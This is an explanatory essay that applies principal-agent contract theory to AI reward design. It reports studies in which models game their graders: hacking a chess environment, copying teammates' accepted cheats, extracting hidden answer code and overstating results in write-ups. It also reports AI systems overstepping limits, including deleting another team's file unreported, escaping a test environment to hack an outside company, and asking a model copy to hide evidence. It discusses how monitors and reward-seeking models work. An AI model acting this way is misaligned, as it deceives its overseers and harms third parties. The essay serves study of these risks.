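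For an AI system in training, the developer mostly determines k. If a monitor detects one inflated unit in ten and the reward function subtracts 2 for each unit detected, k is 0.2. Without such a penalty, k may be no more than the effort of generating a few extra tokens, and it can be negative, since a cheat is often shorter than a solution.

### Jobs with unmeasured parts

A measurement can be accurate about one part of a job and leave out the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 paper by Holmstrom and Milgrom about agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so the principal may do better with weak rewards or none. In the standard example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary might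 be better for the pupils.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a teacher will work ten hours a week for a salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The value of h hours spent on either activity is 10√h, so an even split is worth about 45 and ten hours of test practice about 32. On a salary alone, the teacher will agree to the school's request for an even split. Any bonus for test scores, however small, makes ten hours of test practice the better choice for the teacher. Because the teacher doesn't mind moving hours between the activities, k is zero, and so is k/(1 + k). A teacher who found test practice tedious would have a positive k and could safely receive a small bonus.

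The unmeasured part can also be honesty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from a 1994 paper by Baker and colleagues, in which a repair shop rewards mechanics for completed repairs and so encourages them to falsely tell customers that their cars need work. Their AI example is a self-driving car, which is easier to reward for arriving quickly than for letting other drivers in. The designer may have to reward speed less than they could so that the weaker, less reliable reward for considerate driving still has an effect.

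### Why rewards leave things out

A developer could respond by measuring more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that the measurement can ever be complete, for the same reasons that lawyers and economists give for gaps in contracts. People do not think of everything, extra clauses take time and money to write, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Similarly, a reward function has gaps because its designer overlooked a side effect, stopped refining it at some point, or wanted a quality that nobody yet knows how to score. Leaving a gap can also be sensible if the designer expects to learn more and revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In an example they take from OpenAI, a system that earned points in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling around a few targets without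 finishing the race.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. A reward model trained on human judgements reflects what people value in the situations that designers or annotators provided, and may not carry over to other situations. For instance, it may score long answers higher even when they are no more helpful. Wording rules more carefully won't necessarily help, because a rule such as "no harmful bias" doesn't specify what counts as harmful, or as bias, in each new setting.

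Human contracts also have gaps, but most work tolerably well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone for each box they carry across a room. If a vase turns up in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A worker who broke it might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes would knock it over. Law and custom can be seen as supplying a positive k that the contract does not contain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult such norms, since no designer can write them all into the reward.

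Language models learn a good deal about human norms from their training text, so they may have an advantage over the box-carrying robot. Researchers can test whether this knowledge stops the models from exploiting a faulty measurement.

### Experiments on cheating

A system is reward hacking when it scores well by exploiting the measurement instead of doing the task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, in which a model had to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for it. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the position, and never won a normal game. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. The set-up was extreme because a model told to win gained nothing from honest play, so even a hack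 that took great effort was the better option. In Carroll's examples, by contrast, the agent can always earn a reward through honest work.

Models also cheat on tasks they may be able to do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to new problems. When the record was empty, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks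 of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These last figures don't fit the contract model well. Carroll's agent already knows everything it can do, so seeing another agent's trick wouldn't change its behaviour. Vaid's agents behave more as if unknown actions spread from one agent to another, and a developer who tests a single agent could greatly underestimate L.

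METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into the problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It counted as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any use of a forbidden strategy. The model cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) at which it succeeds half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

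| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The middle figure has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding attempts left several of the longest tasks with no data. R&D World, a trade publication, quotes OpenAI as acknowledging in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

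### Reports that overstate the work

An agent can inflate its measured value without breaking into anything. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. They measured the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

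On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results at similar running times and excluded the parts that broke the task's limits, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by luck alone. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left out its own reruns. Both write-ups also overstated how novel their methods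 were and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, and they are unsure how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The distinction makes little difference to somebody paying by the report. The models could easily rerun experiments because Epoch AI supplied the computing time, but Owen and Bye had to check each result. Newer models that probably had the human method in their training data did better but were no more candid. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method and did not mention it, although it had searched the starting code for the method's initials.

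### Do more capable models cheat more?

The chess results suggest that they do, since o3 was the newer model and hacked far more often. METR's record rate for a strong new model also suggests this, but the broadest recent comparison does not. That comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

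The table gives some of the rates. Those for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. The last column applies each rate to the running example, showing what a principal who pays 20% of measured value would keep on average if every honest run produced 100 and every run with cheating scored 100 but produced nothing.

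| Model | Runs with cheating | Principal's average income |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 79.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 78.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 75.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 72.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 61.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 17.2 |

Some of the strongest models available cheat least, and Google's newer models cheat less than its older one, so capability alone doesn't determine how much a model cheats. In the calculation, a more capable system has a higher L because it has more ways to inflate its score. A model too weak to find the answer file, for example, can't use it to cheat. But the developer's training has a large influence on whether cheating is worthwhile, which depends on k.

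Low rates also don't establish that L is small, because they are averages over 25 scenarios, while the guarantee depends on the worst thing the agent could profitably do on the principal's own task. METR found the overtness of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR worries that if later models show far fewer faults, they may have either become more honest or learned to evade detection. METR thinks that finding out which would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, and that testing a finished model from outside would not be enough.

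### Better graders and hidden checks

A better grader lowers L, and each unit removed adds one unit to the guarantee. The way cheating is graded can make a large difference. In METR's table, treating detected cheating as failure cuts the estimated time horizon by more than 95%. But a grader can only correct for the cheating it detects, and Vaid's experiments suggest that detection is not enough once other agents have seen the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat that the record labelled as accepted. Labelling it as rejected reduced the copying, but most agents still copied it. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. An agent that only weighed reward against cost would have no reason to copy a cheat that it expected the grader to reject.

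Developers can also hide some tests so that an agent can't tailor its work to them. Suppose cheating can inflate the score on the visible tests by 64 but cannot affect the hidden ones, which measure output accurately. If the hidden tests count for three-quarters of the score, the total inflation is at most 16, and the 20% share guarantees the principal 48 instead of nothing. This calculation assumes that the hidden tests stay hidden, but GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about METR's hidden tests. A client can also pay people to inspect some of the work. Inspection is harder to fool than tests but more expensive.

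A grader's accuracy is hard to measure, because detecting cheating usually depends on human inspectors or other language models, and both make mistakes. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, gets around this by planting shortcuts in a well-known set of programming tasks so that a program can automatically detect whether an agent took one. Efroni also varies how much the prompt tells the agent about the shortcut, to test whether a warning also prevents exploits that its writer did not anticipate. This is the earlier distinction between known and unknown actions, since a list of forbidden tricks covers the known ones and the guarantee depends on the unknown ones.

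### Penalties and weaker incentives

Penalising cheating raises k, provided the agent can't avoid the penalty by hiding its cheating better. This is one reason METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training punished suspicious reasoning, a model could escape the punishment by reasoning less openly, and k would fall while appearing to rise. This is a realistic concern because the incidents OpenAI shared with METR include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

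Another option is to reward other measures of success as well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a social network's photo-tagging system could earn rewards for accurate tags, the size of the network, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. They compare this to selling the firm to the agent. An offensive tag would probably hurt the network on all the added measures, even if nobody had thought to penalise it. But these measures are slow and noisy, and noise is a bigger problem for a training algorithm learning from a limited number of examples than for Carroll's risk-neutral agent.

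The case for weaker incentives is more theoretical. It follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument and from the limit of k/(1 + k), but only when inflation has a cost. If inflation is free, a smaller share only makes the agent less willing to do honest work. Weaker incentives are also safer only up to a point. In the table for k = 0.1, cutting α from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the guaranteed output from 60 to 20, because the agent then has too little reason to do the known job. Since the scale of the reward has no effect in GRPO, a developer who uses it would have to raise the penalty for cheating relative to the score instead of shrinking α.

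## What if the agent wants something else, or can do great harm?

The agent in Carroll's model cares only about its payment and its costs, and the worst it can do is produce nothing. Some agents also want things that the principal doesn't pay for, and some can do damage that leaves the principal worse off than before. The model can accommodate both, up to a limit that can be calculated.

### Private benefits

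A private benefit is something the agent gains from an action apart from its payment. A manager may enjoy hiring friends, for instance, whether or not they are any good. In the model, a private benefit is a negative cost. Suppose that no action gives the agent a private benefit of more than B. Carroll points out that adding B to the cost of every action makes all costs nonnegative again and leaves the agent's ranking of its actions unchanged. The theorem therefore still holds, with c + B in place of c. The best share is √((c + B)/E[y]), and the guarantee is

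(√E[y] − √(c + B))².

The same result follows from the agent's choice. An unknown action now has to pay the agent only U₀ − B, because the private benefit makes up the rest. The principal keeps (1 − α)/α times whatever the agent is paid, so the guarantee at a share α is ((1 − α)/α) × (U₀ − B). For the known action that yields 100 at a cost of 4:

| Largest private benefit | Best share | Guarantee | Guarantee if the share stays at 20% |
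|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 30% | 49 | 44 |
| 12 | 40% | 36 | 16 |
| 32 | 60% | 16 | 0 |
| 96 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

At B = 32 and a 60% share, the known action leaves the agent 56. The worst surprise produces only 40. The agent's share of that is 24, and the private benefit of 32 raises its total to 56 as well. The principal keeps 16.

Private benefits do more damage than inflated measurements of the same size. When the agent's share is 20%, each unit of free inflation lowers the guarantee by one unit, but each unit of private benefit lowers it by four, because the agent will give up one unit of pay to get it and the principal then loses four. Raising the share reduces this multiple, so the best share rises with B.

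At B = 96, the private benefit equals the entire surplus from the known action, and no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable if the agent might gain a great deal from bad actions, such as by stealing all the output. Even if the principal paid the agent the whole 100, honest work would leave the agent only 96, so it would rather steal the 100.

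A developer whose rewards are free is in a better position, at least in theory. The guaranteed average output is 100 − (4 + B)/α, which is 90 when B is 96 and α is 10. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed private benefit, though it does not deter free inflation. This advantage assumes that the AI system wants the reward and that B stays the same as the reward grows.

### When output can be negative

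An AI agent with access to a company's files can delete them, just as a farmer can burn down the barn. Suppose output can fall as low as −D. If payments can't be negative, the contract can't be a plain share αy, because the agent would have to pay the principal after a loss.

Paying the agent 20% of any positive output and nothing otherwise can still leave the principal with large losses, because the agent shares in gains but not in damage. Suppose the agent finds a gamble that costs it nothing, yields 200 with probability 0.4, and does 300 of damage the rest of the time. The gamble pays the agent 16 on average, as much as it nets from the known action, so a slightly better chance of success would make it switch. Average output would then be about −100, and the principal would lose about 116 after paying the agent.

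According to Carroll, the best contract in this case is α(y + D), which pays nothing for the worst possible result and a fixed share of everything above it. The agent loses pay for every unit of damage, and it also gets αD for doing nothing.

To find the guarantee, treat y + D as the output. The known action then yields 100 + D at a cost of 4, so the usual formula gives (√(100 + D) − 2)². The principal does not really receive the extra D, so it has to come off again:

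(√(E[y] + D) − √c)² − D = E[y] + c − 2√(c(E[y] + D)).

| Greatest possible damage | Best share | Payment for doing nothing | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 64 |
| 44 | 17% | 7 | 56 |
| 125 | 13% | 17 | 44 |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | 24 |
| 576 | 8% | 44 | 0 |

At D = 300, the worst surprise is a free action that yields 60, of which the principal pays the agent 36 and keeps 24. An action that did the full 300 of damage would pay the agent nothing, so the agent would never choose it. The worst surprise isn't a disaster in the other rows either. The principal's guarantee falls because deterring damage is expensive when the only available penalty is the loss of a payment, since the agent must first be given a payment to lose.

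The guarantee reaches zero when D equals (E[y] − c)²/(4c), which is 576 here. If the known action cost 1 instead of 4, the limit would be about 2,450. The principal can tolerate an agent with more power to do damage when the agent can save less by abandoning its assigned job.

If the agent deposits 30 in the case where D is 300, the contract becomes a plain 10% share of gains and losses, and the guarantee rises from 24 to 54. A developer who sets training rewards needs no deposit, because a reward can be negative. As long as the reward counts all the damage, the guaranteed average output is 100 − 4/α, regardless of D.

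That guarantee concerns average output. Suppose a free action usually yields 110 but does 10,000 of damage one time in a thousand. Its average output is about 99.9, so at α = 1 the agent prefers it to the known action, which is worth 96 to the agent. If a loss of 10,000 would ruin the developer, the reward should count it as more than 10,000.

### When both problems occur together

Private benefits and possible damage make each other worse. With c + B in place of c, the guarantee is

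E[y] + c + B − 2√((c + B)(E[y] + D)).

A private benefit of B = 5 alone leaves a guarantee of 49, and possible damage of 300 alone leaves 24. With both, the guarantee is −11, so the principal would do better not to use the agent. The greatest damage the principal can tolerate falls from 576 with no private benefit to about 230 at B = 5 and about 28 at B = 32. The principal may therefore be able to accept an agent that could do a lot of damage if it wants little besides its pay, or an agent with strong wishes of its own if it can't do much damage.

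The principal can reduce D by restricting what the agent can reach. Cutting D from 576 to 125 raises the guarantee from 0 to 44 if there are no private benefits. But restrictions can fail. *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (Page, 2026) cites a recent incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An estimate of D based on what the agents could do inside the test environment would have been far too low.

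The incident is also an example of harm to someone outside the contract. Carroll's y is value to the principal, so a loss to another company counts only if the principal has to pay for it or chooses to include it. Otherwise, the contract's guarantee to the principal can hold while the agent does serious harm to others.

### What do trained systems come to want?

A landowner can reasonably guess what a farmer wants, but a developer may not know what an AI system will pursue, even if they know every detail of the reward function it was trained on.

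*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates one reason in a small simulation. It uses GRPO to train a simple policy on a reward that depends only on the quality of its actions. The actions also have a trait that the reward ignores, but which may be correlated with quality. The trait becomes more common if the correlation is positive and less common if it is negative. This change is tracked very well by the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait is associated with success. A trait can't spread if none of the available actions display it.

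For example, suppose half of an AI's answers are good, and 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones flatter the reader, so that half of all answers are flattering. If training raises the proportion of good answers to 90% and changes nothing else, 74% of answers will be flattering, even though the reward function has no term for flattery. In the contract model, this habit is a private benefit only if the AI will give up some reward to keep it.

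Training might also produce a system that wants reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. While the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves just like one that shares the developer's aims. To distinguish the two, they gave copies of a model conflicting beliefs about the grader.

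The broken promises described earlier come from one of their tests. Others used harmless coding habits, such as a preference for double quotation marks, and set the grader's supposed wishes against those of users or developers. Across 14 coding evaluations, OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the invented documents set two other authorities against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had just become better at absorbing whatever the documents claimed.

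Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Like the agent that contract theory assumes, a reward-seeker responds to payment. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But a reward-seeker responds to what it believes the grader will reward, so all the difficulties of inflated measurements return. Højmark and colleagues also worry about what happens when there is no grader. The agent's share, α, is then zero, so it has no reason to do anything costly for the principal and will do something else if that brings it even a small private benefit.

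Some models may seek reward for its own sake, and others to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. The test by Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish these motives, but the difference matters for B, because only a model with another goal has a private benefit to gain once the grader is gone. The size of that benefit can't be inferred from the model's good behaviour during training. More training may not help, because a model that correctly predicts its grader already gets high rewards, leaving nothing for training to correct.

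It is unclear how common reward-seeking is. The o3 results come from a single training run, and a later attempt to find the same effect in another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning.

Differences in training might explain this. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. The intuition is that a habit suited to one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind of task, while working out what the grader will reward is reinforced on every kind. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough, and the variety needed follows an approximate power law in the initial rarity. If that is right, one should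 expect to find reward-seeking in the large and varied training runs behind the most capable systems. But a toy model can't establish this, and two real models are too few to test it.

Better measurements may settle the matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It aims to help researchers use numbers to compare and test the qualitative arguments that still dominate the subject. For a developer using the contract model, that would be a step towards estimating B instead of guessing it.

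### Does agency theory predict large losses?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that decades of economic research on agents with their own interests give little cause for alarm about very capable AI agents.

Hanson was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described two ways things might go wrong. In one, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints, and these goals gradually diverge from what people want. In the other, systems that seek influence become entrenched and eventually stop cooperating. For instance, an automated corporation "may just take the money and run".

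Hanson treats both worries as agency problems. An agent whose knowledge and actions are partly hidden can earn more than it would need to take the job, an excess economists call agency rent. The principal may also get less of what it wants. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so if AI agents produce twice as much, people would lose about twice as much to agency problems but still gain overall. Research has found many things that make agency problems worse, including noisy results, hidden information and agents that can easily coordinate, but Hanson knows of no finding that smarter agents make them worse, other things equal. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which are in effect infinitely smart, yet the losses in these models tend to be modest.

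Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable advisers, so Hanson thinks that those who expect AI to be different should have to explain why.

Carroll's theorem supports part of this. The guarantee of 64 allows for any unknown action, including those only a very clever agent would think of, so greater intelligence alone can't push the principal's expected payoff below 64.

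But the modest losses in most economic models are weaker evidence than they look, because the models usually assume more than a perfectly rational agent. As Carroll notes, the principal in most of this literature knows exactly what actions the agent can take, which rules out a catastrophic surprise from the start. The models also tend to assume that somebody will enforce the contract. The child ruler's advisers answer to courts, rivals and relatives who are as capable as they are, and a weaker principal without such protection is in a different position.

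Hanson's claim about proportion can be checked against the formula for the guarantee. In the earlier example, the known action yields 100 at a cost of 4, and with possible damage of 300 the guarantee is 24. If a more capable agent doubles the output, cost and possible damage, the guarantee doubles to 48, as Hanson would expect. If output and cost double but possible damage quadruples to 1,200, the guarantee falls to about −4. The question is therefore whether an agent's power to do damage grows faster than its usefulness.

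Christiano's two scenarios correspond to different assumptions in the model. When measurable goals diverge from real ones, the largest possible inflation, L, grows with capability, and it is subtracted directly from the guarantee. A corporation that takes the money and disappears is Carroll's own example of a case the model can't handle, an agent that steals all the output. Hanson's position therefore requires L, B and D to stay in proportion to the value of the work and the contract to remain enforceable, while Christiano's requires at least one of these conditions to fail.

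Adding the missing danger to the model doesn't resolve the dispute, because the conclusion then follows almost directly from the amount of damage one assumes. The formulas show that a principal in the running example should not use an agent that can do more than 576 of damage, but they can't show how much damage a given AI system could do. The same problem weakens Hanson's appeal to the burden of argument, since a literature that mostly leaves D out can't show how large D is.

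A 20% share leaves the agent 16 per job, and the model does not cover what the agent later does with that pay. Hanson acknowledges the familiar concern that AI systems might save such earnings and come to control most capital, but he regards it as separate from Christiano's concern. It also falls outside Carroll's guarantee, which limits only what the principal can lose on the job.

### Trusting an agent with some tasks

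A principal can use an AI agent for a particular job without first settling whether to delegate every kind of decision to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between delegating any decision and delegating only decisions of a certain kind.

Handing over everything is rational only under very strict conditions. If the principal could learn exactly what the agent believes and wants, the principal would provably have to agree with the agent's preference between any two acts. If the two disagreed about even one pair, the agent might someday face that choice, and the principal would regret having delegated it.

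Delegating a narrower set of decisions is much easier to justify. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely, and the agent will put it at either 60% or 40%. The principal knows that the agent is badly underconfident, because it always rains when the agent says 60% and never when it says 40%. At a price of 0.9, the agent will always refuse the bet, though someone who knew what its forecasts meant would buy whenever it said 60%. The principal still does at least as well by leaving the decision to the agent at any price, because without the agent, the principal would also refuse at 0.9 and would do worse at prices near 0.5.

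The same reasoning applies to an agent with different values. People would rather not pay a financial adviser's fees, but they hire one because the advice is worth more than the fees. In the contract model, the principal is guaranteed 44 on a job where the agent could do at most 125 of damage, and about −29 on a job where it could do 1,000. The principal can therefore use the agent for the first job and not the second.

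Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable agent changes which decisions come up. It may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or get into situations that people would not, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. This can be a reason to use the agent or to avoid it. It also means a principal can't estimate D from the damage a human employee could do in the same job.

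### A weak overseer that sets the rewards

A developer who knew exactly how an AI system's preferences differed from the developer's own could design a reward to cancel the difference. Bergemann and colleagues show that a weaker system can do this for the developer, even if the weaker system is also biased.

The earlier example of an AI agent that buys supplies shows how. The right amount to spend lies between 0 and 100, and the developer's loss is the squared error. This agent wants to overspend by 30, and a second, weaker system monitors it. The monitor doesn't know the right amount, but it can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading the agent's chain of thought. The monitor is also biased, and wants spending to be 10 above the right amount.

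Suppose the monitor can set any reward it likes. It will charge the agent 40 points for each unit spent. The agent then maximises

−(a − θ − 30)² − 40a,

where a is spending and θ is the right amount. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = θ + 10, which is what the monitor wants. A constant charge per unit is enough because the loss is quadratic, so a linear term simply moves the agent's favourite amount. The developer's loss falls from 900 to 100, all of it due to the monitor's own bias.

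Giving the monitor this much power is not always wise, because the monitor will introduce a bias if the agent has none. The next table shows the developer's average loss under different arrangements, including one where the developer writes a menu of rewards and the monitor picks from it.

| What the monitor can do | Agent wants to overspend by 30 | Agent has no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or fix spending at 50 | 900 | 0 |
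| Set upper or lower limits on spending | 633 | 27 |
| Set any reward | 100 | 100 |
| Choose from the developer's menu | 0 | 0 |

The menu has one reward schedule for each bias the agent might have. The schedule for a bias of 30 deducts 60 points per unit, which cancels the bias. The monitor would prefer the schedule for a bias of 20, because the agent would then overspend by 10. To keep the monitor from choosing it, every schedule includes two extreme options, spending 160 or selling off 60 of existing stock, each with a bonus of 3,600 points on top of the usual deduction. Any other amount outside the range from 0 to 100 has a reward of minus infinity.

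The bonus is just too small to tempt an agent whose bias has been fully cancelled. But if the monitor picks the schedule for a bias of 20, the agent still wants to overspend by 10. Whenever the right amount is above 90, the agent wants to go past 100, and the bonus then makes 160 its best choice. The monitor gets what it wants 90% of the time and a very bad result the other 10%, so its average loss rises from 100 to about 303. It does better to choose the schedule that matches the agent's true bias. Overstating the bias fails for the same reason in reverse. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any bias the monitor might have, as long as the developer knows an upper limit on that bias and makes the absurd options extreme enough.

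This handles the problem of private benefits well, since the developer gets the ideal result without knowing what either system wants. But it depends on conditions that a real developer may not meet. Rewards have to be free, and the developer has to be able to rule out actions entirely. Losses have to be quadratic for these schedules to work. The agent has to respond to the reward exactly as the model assumes, and the monitor has to see the agent's bias without error.

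The last condition looks especially doubtful for reward-seeking systems. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A monitor that relied on written reasoning could easily misjudge what such a system was trying to achieve.

The menu also leads to large losses when the monitor makes honest mistakes. Suppose the monitor reports what it sees, but its reading of the agent's bias is always 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. The agent then chooses one of the absurd options a tenth of the time, and the developer's average loss is about 513. With the same errors, a monitor that could set any reward would produce an average loss of only 200, even with its own bias. The threat also works only if the agent can carry out the absurd actions, so the developer has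 to be willing to let them happen. That may be tolerable for a wasted order of supplies, but it is harder to accept when the extreme action could do the kind of damage that the oversight was meant to prevent.

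## Do AI systems work harder for a promised payment?

Carroll's guarantee assumes only one thing about the agent's choice: it leaves the agent with at least as much, after costs, as the best action the principal knows the agent could take. An agent that misjudges its options or doesn't care about being paid may choose an action that leaves it with less. This is a particular worry when the principal promises a payment to an AI system itself.

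### What a bad choice costs the principal

Suppose the agent's choice can leave it with up to r less than U₀, its best payoff from known actions:

αE[y] − c ≥ U₀ − r.

An error of size r has the same effect on the guarantee as a private benefit of that size, so the guarantee becomes

((1 − α)/α) × (U₀ − r).

An error that loses the agent r can therefore lose the principal up to r(1 − α)/α, or 4r at a 20% share. At that share, if the known action yields 100 at a cost of 4, U₀ is 16. A shortfall of 2 can then reduce the principal's guarantee from 64 to 56, and a shortfall of 16 can reduce it to zero. As with private benefits, a principal who expects a larger r should offer a larger share.

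If the errors grow with the stakes, offering a larger share does not help. An agent that always secures at least 90% of its best known payoff lowers the guarantee by 10% at every share, so the best share is still 20%, which guarantees 57.6. An agent that ignores payment can miss its entire payoff however much the principal offers.

Small errors matter most when two actions are nearly tied. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, point out that assuming an agent breaks exact ties in the principal's favour is different from assuming it gives up small gains. If the farmer can do only careful or light work, a one-third share leaves the farmer about 8.3 either way. A tiny misjudgement could then lead to light work, which cuts the landowner's income from 66.7 to 26.7. At a 40% share, careful work is better for the farmer by 4, and the landowner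 still gets 60. Collina and colleagues call a policy stable if every alternative is either clearly worse for the agent or almost as good for the principal. They show how to find linear contracts that are both stable and close to the best available, and give an example of another principal-agent problem where this is impossible. Unknown actions can always create new near-ties, but the formula above limits the principal's loss.

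### Offers of money

Experimental economists often pay volunteers to do dull tasks, to see how effort responds to pay. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving a small sudoku. Each model did each task 20 times under each set of instructions.

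Average accuracy was 68.6% when the instructions promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when they stated there was no pay. When the instructions also told the model it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% with or without the offer. Each average covers 3,680 answers, so the experiment could have missed an effect of one or two percentage points, but not a large one. On individual tasks, the offer helped some models and hurt others, with no clear pattern.

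Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model has no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computation. Their design can't really establish this. On four of the eight tasks, average accuracy was already 90% or more. They also capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, and set the reasoning effort to "high" on models that allow it to vary. These settings left models little room to reason for longer.

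A threat did no better in a smaller test. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports an experiment with 60 checkable office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. A model succeeded on 90% of the tasks with a neutral prompt and 86.7% with a prompt that made its bonus and "continued employment" depend on success, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nearly all the room for improvement was in 15 scheduling tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

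### Rewards that models seem to prefer

A model might be indifferent to money and still care about other things. When researchers ask a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, its choices tend to form a consistent ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

The researchers first had each model choose between outcomes such as saving a given number of people of one nationality or another. The rankings they fitted to these choices predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison paired a piece written for an outcome in the top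 third of the model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged the pairs without knowing which outcome each piece was written for.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges chose the piece in italics |
|---|---|
| *High-ranked outcome* or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
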